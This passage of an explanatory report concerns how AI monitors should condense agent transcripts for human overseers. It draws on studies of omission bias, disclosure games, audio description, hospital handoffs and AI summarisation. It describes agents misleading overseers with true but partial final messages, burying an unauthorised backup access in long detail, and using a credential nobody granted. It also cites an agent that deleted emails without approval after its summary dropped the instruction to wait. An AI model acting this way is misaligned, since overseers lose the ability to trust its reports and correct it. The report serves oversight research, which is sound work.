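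Some students saw a version with only three of the main branches. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories were probably incomplete, so there was an "other" category for remaining problems. If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have assigned the failures from those branches to "other". The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

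| Who judged | Missing branches | Share that "other" should have had | Share it actually had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The figures in the third column come from the same kind of people, who saw the full tree. For example, students who saw the full tree assigned 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and nearly 8% to other problems. Students who saw the tree without those three branches assigned most of those branches' failures to the battery, fuel and engine instead.

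The mechanics (only 29 of them) must have known that ignition systems fail, yet they still underestimated "other" by half. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches, but they didn't fully correct for them. Expertise seems to help somewhat, but a company shouldn't expect experienced overseers to supply whatever a report leaves out.

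Part of the reason may be that people can't easily think of causes nobody has mentioned. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also consider whether people find the categories ambiguous and whether they find the tree credible. Credibility could be a particular problem for monitors, because the more an overseer trusts a monitor, the more reasonable it is to assume that the monitor would have mentioned anything important.

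Suppose a monitor offers two explanations for step 231: the agent was checking its work, or it was taking a shortcut. The fault tree results suggest that the overseer would give too little thought to a third possibility, such as instructions an attacker hid in a file the agent read. Adding "or some other reason" probably wouldn't help much, because the students and mechanics had such a category and underused it. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. A monitor that lists only some of the ways an action could cause harm may therefore make the action seem safer.

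Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested an omission that is easier to notice. Their participants read about legal disputes and predicted how many jurors, who had seen arguments from both sides, would favour the plaintiff. Participants who saw only one side's arguments leaned towards that side, even though anyone can tell that a lawsuit has another. They were more confident than participants who saw both sides, and generally less accurate.

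Brenner and colleagues also found that the bias shrank when they asked participants to assess how strong the other side's case was. A monitor could easily do the same by asking the overseer a specific question, such as "What would the owner of the backup say about this?" That is more likely to make the overseer think of the missing permission than a general warning that the report is incomplete.

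In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke asked participants to estimate the average of a set of numbers. They first guessed whether it was above or below 100, and then mostly saw numbers that agreed with their guess. Enke told them how these numbers were selected, so someone who guessed "above" could work out that most of the hidden numbers were low and adjust the estimate downwards.

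Many participants didn't adjust for the hidden numbers and just averaged the ones they saw. Enke's further tests suggest that, for many of them, the hidden numbers never came to mind. Fewer people made the mistake when the calculation was easier, so they were capable of the reasoning but had less attention to spare for it in the harder version. An overseer near the end of a long queue probably has little attention to spare too.

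Overseers also see a selected sample. An overseer who reviews 80 flagged transcripts a day and finds one real problem could easily conclude that agents misbehave in about one of every 80 jobs, when the true rate in the earlier example was one in 10,000. Someone who read only the agents' own final messages would probably underestimate the rate.

*Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter from a CIA book on intelligence analysis, warns analysts that people seldom take the absence of evidence into account. Enke's participants had more than a general warning, since they knew the exact rule, but many still ignored the hidden numbers. Monitors should therefore not leave out an important fact just because the overseer knows reports are incomplete.

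### Misleading people with true statements

The participants in these experiments drew false conclusions from accurate information. People can also mislead each other this way on purpose. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. In one of its examples, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. The seller knows it has, but replies that it started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

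Paltering is more active than leaving something out. The buyer asked a direct question and got a true answer in place of the one they needed. More than half of the business executives surveyed admitted to paltering in negotiations. They tended to think it was more acceptable than lying, but people who found out it had been done to them judged it almost as harshly as a lie.

An agent's final message can have the same effect. "I moved the database and confirmed that all 38 tables are complete" would be true in the database case, and it would sound like a full account of the night's work. If a monitor copies that sentence into its report, even with no intent to deceive, the overseer gets the same false impression from a source they have more reason to trust. The monitor has to check what the overseer would believe after reading the whole report, because checking each sentence for accuracy won't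 prevent this.

Rogers and colleagues also found that negotiators who paltered (misled with true statements) risked damaging their reputation when the other side found out. Overseers might similarly lose trust in a monitor whose reports turned out to be true but misleading, and then spend extra time checking reports that were fine. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI monitors.

### What silence means

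In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a theory of how people can learn from what others choose not to tell them. In the theory, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so every seller with anything good to report discloses it.

Jin, Luca and Martin studied this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one.

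Suppose that every sender stays silent at first. The receiver's best guess is then 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better by reporting, so they report. The remaining silent senders have a 1, 2 or 3, so the best guess falls to 2. Senders with a 3 now gain by reporting, which lowers the best guess to 1.5, and then senders with a 2 report as well. Only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain by reporting, so the receiver knows that any sender who is still silent has a 1.

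Real senders reported high numbers but often hid low ones, and receivers who heard nothing guessed too high on average. The senders who stayed silent had mostly predicted this, and they benefited from hiding low numbers. Receivers became more suspicious when they learned the true number after every round, but many remained too trusting without that feedback.

Overseers rarely get such feedback, because usually nobody opens a transcript the monitor didn't mention and tells them what was in it. The experiment therefore suggests that overseers will also be too trusting, although their problem differs from the receivers'. A sender in the game always knows the number and can report it, but a monitor may be silent because nothing happened, because it missed something, or because it found something but had no room for it.

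Innocent reasons for silence weaken the theory even when receivers reason perfectly. Take ten senders, two with each number, and suppose that one sender in each pair is unable to report. The five who can't report have an average of 3. If the senders with a 1 and a 2 who could report stay silent too, the average number among the seven silent senders is

$$\frac{(1+2+3+4+5) + (1+2)}{7} \approx 2.6$$

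The receiver's best guess after silence is now 2.6, so a sender with a 2 gains by staying silent, while a sender with a 3 still does better by reporting. The receiver can't tell senders who are withholding low numbers from those who had no choice but to stay silent.

In the database case, the agent is more like a sender than the monitor is, because it had information about its own use of the credential and could easily have reported it. But if the company asks for a two-sentence final message, the length limit is an innocent reason for the agent to leave out the backup. The company can remove that reason by requiring every agent to list the credentials it used. If an agent then leaves one off the list, the overseer has much stronger grounds for suspicion.

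For the monitor, the overseer needs to know how likely it was to report harm if there was any. Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the chance that a harmful transcript leads to a report, and $g$ the chance that a harmless one does. If the overseer hears nothing about a transcript, the chance that it is harmful is

$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)(1-g)}$$

If $r$ is close to 1, silence is very reassuring. If $r$ is no higher than $g$, it isn't reassuring at all.

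How much an overseer can infer from hearing nothing about a transcript depends on which flags the monitor reports. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged nine of the ten harmful transcripts, but the overseer had time for only 80 of its 1,009 flags. If the monitor picked those 80 at random, a harmful transcript had only about a 7% chance of being among them. Hearing nothing about a transcript would then lower the chance that it was harmful only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,800. If the monitor instead ranked the nine harmful transcripts it flagged at the top, hearing nothing would lower that chance to about 1 in 100,000.

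The overseer sees 80 reports either way and can't tell from them which kind of monitor they have. Most unreported transcripts are harmless in both cases, because most transcripts are harmless. To know how strongly the lack of a report suggests that a transcript is harmless, someone has to measure $r$ for the whole process, including the filters and the limit on reports. They also have to measure it separately for each kind of harm, because a monitor that is very good at reporting deleted files could still miss nearly all misused credentials.

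Silence within a report raises a similar problem. If a monitor always reports when an agent lacked permission, the overseer can reasonably take silence to mean that the agent had it. But if the monitor reports this only when there is room, the overseer may draw the same conclusion without good reason. A monitor should either report missing permission every time or tell the overseer that it hasn't checked.

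### Three questions about an omission

A monitor can leave out a fact that wouldn't change the overseer's decision or that the overseer would infer correctly. If the overseer couldn't infer the fact but would know to ask about it, leaving it out delays them but doesn't mislead them, provided they can get an answer before they have to act. Leaving out a fact is dangerous when it would change the decision and the overseer could neither infer it nor know to ask about it.

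Suppose the draft report on the database job reads "The agent moved the customer database and opened a customer backup at step 231." The monitor could sort some of the missing facts like this:

| Missing fact | Would it change the decision? | Could the overseer infer it? | Would they know to ask? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checked the row counts | No | Probably | Not needed | Leave it out |
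| The backup contains customer records | Yes | Yes, from "customer backup" | Not needed | Leave it out |
| Nobody had given the agent the credential | Yes | No, they would assume it had permission | No | Include it |
| The agent didn't mention the backup in its final message | Yes | No, they would assume it did | No | Include it |
| The credential still works | Yes | No | Only if they know about the credential | Include it, or say where to check |

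The last row depends on the third, because an overseer who doesn't know about the credential can't ask whether it still works. Once the monitor mentions it, the question is obvious, and the overseer can look up the answer. When space is short, a monitor should favour facts that lead the overseer to ask the right questions over others that seem equally serious. Including the seven words "with a credential nobody had given it" makes several other omissions much safer.

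The answers also depend on the reader. An overseer who works with the database every day may know that agents never have access to that backup, but someone covering a colleague's shift may not. If the monitor doesn't know who will read the report, it should assume the reader knows less.

The first question is the easiest to answer too generously, since almost any fact could change a decision in some circumstances. Naming the decision helps. If the overseer is choosing between changing the credential, calling the backup's owner and closing the case, the monitor can ask which they would choose with the fact and which without it. If too many facts still qualify, the monitor should put first those whose absence would lead to the most harmful mistake.

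A monitor isn't well placed to answer the second question alone, for the same reason that Braun and Starr weren't. It has read the transcript, so the missing fact may seem easy to guess. A company could check with a version of Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment, giving some overseers a report with a particular fact and others the same report without it, and recording what each group decides. It would also ask the overseers who weren't given the fact what else they wanted to know before showing it to them.

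If both groups make the same decisions, the monitor can probably leave that kind of fact out. If their decisions differ but most people in the second group asked about the fact, omitting it wastes time. If their decisions differ and hardly anyone asked, the omission is misleading, and the monitor should include that kind of fact every time. Asking overseers whether they had enough information would be much less useful, because the people who had only half of the arguments about the school thought they had enough.

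A company could not run this experiment for every report, but it could for common kinds of fact, such as missing permission, deleted data, or a difference between what an agent did and what it told its user. The questions also don't help with facts the monitor has missed. If the monitor mistook step 231 for a routine part of the move, it shares the overseer's error and has no more reason to check.

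## How short can a report be, and how should it be arranged?

A monitor can use the three-question test to pick out the facts an overseer must have, but in a complicated case those facts may still fill a page. Reading time is only a small part of the problem, because at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, the overseer would spend half a minute of their six on a 120-word report. The larger problem is that they may take in only some of it and miss the part that should decide the case.

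### What listeners remember

In *Less is More*, Fresno, Castellà Mate and Soler Vilageliu (2014) compared long and short audio descriptions of film characters. They played four eight-to-nine-minute clips, each with five characters, to 44 blind and partially sighted people. The descriptions gave either eight or four physical traits for each character, either all at once or in two parts at different points in the clip. Each participant heard one clip in each of the four versions, then said what they could remember about two of the characters and answered yes-or-no questions about them.

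Participants recalled a larger share of the traits from the short descriptions, but fewer traits in total. They recalled 52% of the four traits in the short descriptions, or about 2.1, and 41% of the eight in the long ones, or about 3.3.

Whether the short version is better depends on which traits people remembered, and the averages don't show that. Ten volunteers who had watched the clips with the picture agreed on the eight most relevant traits for each character and voted for the four that mattered most. The short descriptions contained only those four. If people who heard the long version were equally likely to remember each of the eight, they remembered about 1.6 of the important four, compared with 2.1 for people who heard the short version. If the important traits were also the easiest to remember, the difference would be smaller or might disappear.

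Participants didn't invent significantly more traits after a long description than after a short one, and they did about as well on the yes-or-no questions. Only those with weaker short-term memory made more mistakes on these questions after the long version (17% against 13%).

Dividing the description in two raised recall from 43% to 50%. People with weaker short-term memory benefited most, improving from 40% to 50%, while the change for the others was too small to be significant. The two parts came at different times, so the result is better evidence for sending a report in instalments than for breaking one page into paragraphs.

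An overseer can also reread a report, which these listeners couldn't do, so the percentages don't apply directly to reports. The overseer still relies on memory after closing the report to search the transcript, or when connecting a case with one from last week.

In a follow-up, *What Should I Say?*, Fresno, Castellà and Soler-Vilageliu (2016) looked at which traits people remembered from the long descriptions. People remembered age best, with recall just over 60% when the description came in two parts. Recall was just over 50% for height and weight, about 40% for clothes and below 40% for facial features. Fresno and colleagues suggest that describers short of time should favour the traits people remember best.

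The participants' own preferences are a reason to doubt that advice. When asked what they would want if time were short, almost three quarters chose height and weight. Only 15% chose age, because they could guess it from the character's voice. The voice probably also helped them remember the age. If people remember a fact well because they keep hearing it from another source, repeating it in a monitor's report adds little.

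Participants often remembered what a detail implied after forgetting the detail itself. Of those who had forgotten one character's blue shirt or grey trousers, 60% remembered that he was well dressed. Most remembered that another character was deeply depressed, but fewer remembered his bandaged wrists. Fresno and colleagues therefore propose stating the implication directly for important characters, as in "a neat-looking man in his late thirties".

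An overseer will probably remember that an agent used access it hadn't been granted, but forget that this happened at step 231. A monitor can describe what happened in plain words and put the step number where the overseer can look it up later. The general description needs as much care as the details, because the overseer might otherwise remember something the facts don't support, such as "the agent stole customer data".

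### Can a reader decide better with less?

Economists have an argument for withholding information even from readers with perfect memories. In *Attention Management* (2020), Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei consider a sender who wants a reader to make good decisions, and a reader who wants the same but also wants to limit the effort of reading. They prove that giving the reader everything is always best only if there are just two possibilities to tell apart. With more possibilities, the reader must choose which differences to study, and may choose badly from the sender's point of view.

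Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2022), works this out for three possibilities. Suppose an overseer can leave an agent alone (0), restrict it (1) or shut it down (2), or choose something in between, such as a light restriction at 0.5. Each response is the right one in a third of cases. The overseer tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-\theta)^2\bigr] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert \nu-\mu\rVert^2\bigr]$$

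Here $\theta$ is the right response and $a$ the one the overseer chooses, so the first term is the loss from wrong responses. In the second term, $\mu$ stands for the overseer's beliefs before reading and $\nu$ for their beliefs afterwards. The more the overseer learns, the further their beliefs move and the more attention it costs, at a price set by $\kappa$. The monitor cares only about the first term. With $\kappa = 1$, the overseer's main options look like this:

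| What the overseer learns | Loss from wrong responses | Cost of attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Everything | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Roughly whether the case is mild or severe | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Only whether to shut the agent down | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With a full report, the overseer reads just enough to sort cases into mild and severe, because this rough impression has the lowest total. Cases that call for a restriction fall into either group by chance. A "mild" case then has a two-thirds chance of needing no action and a one-third chance of needing a restriction, so the overseer responds with 1/3, which is never exactly right.

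Suppose the monitor reports only whether the agent needs shutting down. The overseer can no longer sort cases into mild and severe, because the report doesn't separate agents to leave alone from agents to restrict. Their best option is to take in the whole report, shut down every agent that needs it, and lightly restrict the rest. The average loss from wrong responses falls from 0.22 to 0.17, even though the monitor has told them less.

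If attention takes little effort ($\kappa$ no higher than 0.5), a full report is best, since the overseer will take in all of it. If $\kappa$ is above 2, the overseer ignores any report. A full report is also best when there are only two possibilities. For example, if the only question were whether the agent had permission, withholding evidence about it couldn't help.

The gain in the example requires the overseer to use 50% more attention, 0.33 instead of 0.22, and if total attention is fixed, the extra has to come from other cases. If the company counts the overseer's effort as a loss to itself, the full report is better, because the overseer's choice is then also best for the company.

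The optimal policy in theory can also be one that no monitor should follow. With $\kappa$ between 0.5 and about 0.86, the best policy in this example presents some extreme cases as middling ones, so the overseer would only restrict some agents that needed shutting down. That minimises the average squared error, but squared error is a poor measure when one mistake can be a disaster. The model also assumes that readers know how the sender selects information and allow for it perfectly, which many of Enke's participants failed to do.

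Real readers may not choose well what to focus on, either. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues measured how much people would pay to make a task easier (*Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, 2020). People would pay more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it should have been if they had correctly judged how much effort attention takes them. Experience and feedback didn't always correct this. These results make it more useful for a monitor to guide an overseer's attention, but riskier to base that guidance on a model of a perfectly rational reader.

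A related model by Bloedel and Segal leads to more practical advice. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that a sender who shares the reader's interests should give a definite recommendation when the right action is clear, and full information when it is less clear. A monitor might need one line for an agent deleting live customer records, and several for the database job.

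The advice changes when the sender and the reader want different things. Bloedel notes that a sender may then provide detail to distract the reader, and *Attention Manipulation* (2017) shows how a firm that has to disclose an unwelcome fact can bury it under irrelevant ones. An agent could do the same by mentioning the backup halfway through a long account of the 38 tables it moved. This would disclose the access, but a hurried reader would probably miss it. A monitor should pull such a fact out of the agent's message and not treat a long message as a sign of openness.

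### When a category hides the exception

The simplest way to shorten a report is to replace many items with a word that covers them all, as the ITC did with the drawing room's furnishings. A long list can leave the listener with fragments and no overall impression. But the ITC makes an exception for programmes about antiques and furniture, and the same caution applies whenever one item matters. The full list includes a gilt-framed portrait above the fireplace. If the plot later depended on the man in the portrait, a listener told only that the room was comfortable would not know the portrait was there.

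In the database case, a monitor could accurately report that the agent had permission for 99.8% of its steps, or 411 out of 412, which sounds like praise. The figure would be the same whether the remaining step opened a temporary file or copied every customer's records. It also rises as the agent does more harmless work. In a job ten times as long, the same breach would leave the agent at 99.98%.

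Averages across agents have a similar fault, because they hide how incidents are distributed. Suppose a daily summary gives an average of 0.1 unauthorised backups opened per agent, for thirty agents. Three agents could have opened one each, or one agent could have opened all three. The second case is more worrying, because an agent that keeps looking for backups is a bigger concern than three that each took a shortcut.

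A monitor can group items under one category if it names any exception: "The agent had permission for 411 of 412 steps, but not for opening a customer backup at step 231." For a group of agents, it can give the worst case next to the average. Before grouping items, it should check whether the overseer would respond to all of them the same way, and separately describe any that would get a different response. This takes more work than giving a general impression, because the monitor has to examine each item.

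### The database case at three lengths

Twelve words are about enough for one line in a queue. This line is true:

> The agent successfully moved the customer database overnight, opening one backup file.

An overseer would read it as a routine job. The same number of words can correct that impression:

> The agent opened a customer backup with a credential nobody gave it.

The new version drops the move, its success and the time. The overseer loses little, because software can print the job's name and finishing time next to the line. The new version also omits a more important fact, which is that the agent didn't mention the backup in its final message. That fact and the missing permission both belong in a report, but they don't both fit in twelve words. The missing permission should take priority because it gives the overseer a reason to open the case, where they can learn about the message.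 If the line mentioned only the incomplete message, the overseer might assume the agent had left out something trivial.

Lines this short help an overseer decide what to read next. An overseer could read one for each of the 1,009 daily flags in about 50 minutes, while reading 120 words on each would take more than eight hours. But only nine of the flags are real, and people often miss rare targets in long searches, so short lines can't replace a good ranking.

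About 40 words are enough to act on:

> You need to decide whether to change a credential that may still work. At step 231, the agent moving the customer database used the credential to open a customer backup. Nobody had given the agent this credential, and its final message doesn't mention the backup.

An overseer who reads only this can change the credential, and knows where in the transcript to look. They still don't know what the agent did with the backup. Suppose the transcript shows that it compared some row counts and closed the backup at step 236. A report of about 120 words has room for that, and for the limits of what the monitor knows:

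| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Decide whether to change a backup credential now and call the backup's owner. |
| Decisive fact | The agent moving the customer database opened a customer backup with a credential nobody had given it. Its final message mentions neither. |
| Evidence | The agent found the credential in a settings file (step 88) and used it at step 231. It compared row counts and closed the backup at step 236. No later step sends data outside the company. |
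| Not checked | Whether the credential still works, whether the owner would have allowed this, and whether the backup server's own log agrees with the transcript. |
| On request | The text of steps 88 and 225 to 240, the agent's instructions, its final message, and other jobs that read the file. |

### Why the layers come in this order

Overseers will often stop reading early, so a monitor should arrange the report so that they can safely stop after any layer. Someone who stops after the first two layers will miss some details but won't believe anything false about the permission.

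The decision comes first because it tells the overseer what to look for in the rest of the report. But it may also keep the overseer from considering other responses. People who saw a shortened fault tree gave too little thought to causes it didn't list, and an overseer who reads "change the credential" may likewise not think to stop other agents that have read the same settings file. When several responses are plausible, the monitor should name more than one.

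The report should give the step number of each piece of evidence so that the overseer can check it. The overseer can read steps 88 and 231 in seconds, but finding them among 412 steps could take the whole six minutes. Step numbers also make it easier to catch a monitor that has misread the transcript, provided the overseer opens a few of the cited steps.

The "not checked" layer has to list specific points, such as "whether the credential still works", which someone can check in a minute. A general warning gives the overseer nothing to do. An unchecked point that could change the decision should appear earlier in the report, as in the 40-word version, where the possibility that the credential still works is in the first sentence.

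The monitor could show the 12-word line in the queue and the 120-word report when the overseer opens the case, so the overseer doesn't have to read 120 words about every case. These lengths are examples, and a company would have to test them with its own overseers.

### Pausing for detail, or waiting for a request

Audio describers have two ways of giving detail that doesn't fit between lines of dialogue. With extended description, the programme pauses automatically for a longer description. DCMP advises placing it before the content it explains, so that blind students get the information at about the same time as sighted ones. With on-demand description, viewers ask for detail when they want it.

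In *Describe Now*, Cheema, Seifi and Fazli (2024) tried the on-demand approach with 20 blind and partially sighted people and seven kinds of video. Viewers pressed one key for a concise AI-generated description and another for a detailed one.

In an earlier experiment, ten legally blind people watched four clips and asked aloud whenever they felt they were missing something (Chapdelaine, 2010, *In-Situ Study of Blind Individuals Listening to Audio-Visual Contents*). They asked most often about the action, which accounted for 52% of requests from the totally blind participants and 60% from those with some sight. Almost all the questions about facial expressions came from the totally blind group. The study led to a video player with standard and extended description, plus buttons for asking about the action, the actors and the scene.

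These differences between viewers are a good reason to provide detail on request. If a monitor explained the settings file in every report, even an overseer who knows the database well would have to read the explanation.

But people ask for detail only when something makes them want it. Cheema and colleagues' participants called up descriptions when, for example, the soundtrack referred to something visual or they heard a sound they wanted explained. An overseer who reads that the agent moved the database, "opening one backup file", has no such prompt, so offering detail on demand can't make up for a misleading first line.

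About half of the requests in Chapdelaine's experiment were made to confirm something the viewer already partly understood. If overseers behave similarly, they will often open the detail to check what they have just read. The monitor should then show them the original transcript steps, because a longer explanation in its own words would repeat any mistake it had made.

Extended description is a better model for a few serious cases. For instance, the system could show the relevant steps and require the overseer to look at them before approving an agent's request to delete a customer's records. This takes time from other cases, and if the monitor did it often, overseers would soon click through without looking.

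### Fixed formats in hospitals

Hospitals have tested reports with a fixed structure on a much larger scale. When doctors finish a shift, they hand their patients over to the next team, and leaving out a fact can harm a patient. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists the parts of I-PASS, a widely used handoff format, as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness, and synthesis by the receiver. The first four resemble a layered report because they cover how serious the case is, what has happened, what to do, and what to watch for. In the last part, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

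*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared nine hospitals before and after they introduced the I-PASS handoff program, over 10,740 patient admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests the patients hadn't simply become healthier. Doctors included more of the key facts, yet spoken handoffs took about the same time, 2.5 minutes per patient versus 2.4 before.

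This is encouraging because it means a fixed format can add important facts without making a report longer. But the hospitals also trained their staff, observed handovers and ran a campaign to maintain the new habits, so the format may explain only part of the improvement. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals.

Other studies found more mixed results. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handovers and found lasting improvement in eight of nine measures of quality, but no significant change in readmissions. In *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols*, Keebler, Lazzara and Patzer (2016) combined earlier studies and found that handovers in a standard format conveyed more information and improved patients' outcomes.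 They also warned that these handovers can take longer and that people still leave things out. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, concludes that I-PASS probably improves patients' outcomes, based mostly on data from teaching hospitals.

People can also start filling in a format without thinking. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review of handovers between hospital departments, argues that the benefit depends partly on whether staff use the format to pass on uncertainty that the next person can act on. A monitor could easily fill in its reports mechanically too, listing the same three items under "not checked" every time. A company can look for this by comparing this layer of the report across very different cases.

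Overseers could also borrow the practice of repeating information back. A doctor who hears a handover can ask questions, and the colleague giving it can correct misunderstandings on the spot. An overseer reading a written report has neither advantage unless the company builds it in. Before an overseer closes one of the few cases with the largest possible losses, the system could ask them to write one sentence about what the agent did. If they write "The agent checked a backup" about the database job, the monitor should show them step 231 again.

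## What do AI-written summaries leave out?

The monitor can write the 120-word report on the database job only if it noticed steps 88 and 231 and still has both available. That is reasonable to assume for one transcript of 412 steps. But no model can read a week of work by hundreds of agents at once, so a monitor that covers them has to write its report from summaries and can't include anything they left out.

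### Summarising the summaries

Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website could be a harmless test of the site, or one of thousands of fake clicks on adverts. A monitor has to look at many requests together to tell these apart.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's solution, hierarchical summarisation. A model first summarises what the user wanted and what happened in the real world in each interaction, condensing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read) to a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on what that user has been doing. The report includes a harm rating and cites typical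 interactions so that staff can check them. The system also flagged some dangers its instructions didn't list, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

When summaries are themselves summarised, a rare detail reaches the overseer only if every stage keeps it. Suppose a company summarises each job, then each agent's week, then the work of all its agents. If each stage keeps a decisive detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the overseer $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the time.

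In the database case, the summary of the job might read "moved the database and checked it against a backup". The agent's weekly summary might read "moved thirty databases without errors", and the company's summary might mention only routine maintenance. All three are true, but the first already omits the credential, and the later summaries cannot restore it.

Summarizing in stages also leaves little room for each transcript. In one example, from *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model cut transcripts of about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000 each, then condensed 36 of those summaries into one of 10,000 tokens. Each transcript got an average of about 280 tokens in the final summary, roughly half a percent of its original length.

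Anthropic's staff compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. This is reassuring about ordinary interactions, but it is weak evidence that summaries keep rare details. If one transcript in a hundred contained a decisive detail, a summariser that always omitted it could still score 99% for completeness.

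The reports on each user are harder to check. Staff checked a report only if it suggested misuse, by reading the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable, but this procedure couldn't reveal harm that a report had left out entirely.

### How much goes missing?

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 450 notes on primary care consultations, which GPT-4 wrote under 18 different set-ups. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence and whether the note left out anything relevant. They counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

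| | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 1,712 | 191 |
| Rate | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Major errors | 286 | 84 |
| Share that were major | 17% | 44% |

The two rates have different bases, so the counts are a better comparison. There were more than three major omissions for every major invention, or about two major omissions for every three notes. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that inventions were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were far more omissions overall. These counts include set-ups that the researchers tried and rejected.

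Newer models leave things out too. Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for thorough reviews of 21 long recordings and papers. Another model had listed about fifty facts from each source, and the reviews covered about two-thirds of them. When Gemini was asked to transcribe the same sources, its transcripts included 99.7% of the missing facts, so it had lost them while writing the reviews. A larger reasoning budget didn't help, because the model used it to plan the review. The facts varied in importance, so a review wouldn't necessarily omit a third of the decisive ones.

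For a monitor, the type of fact a summary loses matters more than the number lost. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact numbers and exceptions to general rules first, because they favour broad patterns. A misused credential is one such exception.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, measured something similar in agents' transcripts. They wanted to know whether a company could condense each transcript once, then use the short record to check rules that it wrote later. A small Gemma 4 model wrote the records without seeing any rules. For 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, the researchers counted how often the record kept that detail with the action.

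Prose accounts kept the relevant information 71% of the time, while records with fixed sections kept it only 30% of the time, or 57% after the researchers had trained the model to write them. One record with fixed sections merged ten purchases into a single line and left out an amount that a spending rule depended on. A fixed format doesn't guarantee that a model will fill it in well, even though one may have helped hospital staff hand over patients.

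Even so, the prose records were often more useful than the full transcripts. A model that read the records was at least as accurate as the same model reading the transcripts on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four. For rules that combined several facts, it caught 60% of violations with false alarms held to at most 10%. The same model caught 6% when it read the full transcripts, and a larger model caught 45%. Leaving out the right details evidently makes the rest easier for AI readers to find, but no human readers were tested.

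The records did worse when the evidence was in long file contents, command output or the wording of a message. They also failed when they didn't make clear whether the user or the agent had acted. In the database case, the credential was in a settings file, where these records tended to lose evidence.

### Losing the rule that makes an action wrong

An overseer can't recognise a breach of instructions if the summary has dropped the instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this loss happens in compaction, where an agent running out of room replaces its history with a summary and carries on. The researchers told an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those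 the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

In larger tests, the methods that Wang and colleagues compared kept only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. Two of them just cut text and kept almost none. Even the best performer, GPT-5.4-mini, ranged from 98% in one kind of session to 7% in another. The methods kept much more when histories were shorter. In one set of agent sessions, the better methods kept around 90% of instructions from histories of 10,000 tokens, and far fewer from histories ten times as long.

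Summaries can also contain invented rules. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), two AI readers checked summaries that agents had written for their successors. They confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries and an invented permission in 0.1% to 1.3%. They read only the summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. Invented permissions are much rarer than lost instructions, but one could make opening the backup look approved. A monitor should take permissions from the original instructions, never from the agent's summary.

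### Details that become important later

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the rest of a session will need. A wrong prediction is a serious problem for a monitor that follows a long job by updating a running summary, because the summary may no longer mention the settings file from step 88 when the agent uses the credential.

An experiment with recent models shows how much this can hurt performance. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents explored 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each world, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Each agent saw only the previous note and its own round. For four of the six models, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent with full memory did after four rounds. For the other two, it did only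 as well as the single agent did after two and a half or three.

When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol contained a correct fact, the next note kept it 89% of the time, close to the 90% assumed in the earlier calculation. But a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. The notes passed on conclusions well but lost clues that nobody had yet understood.

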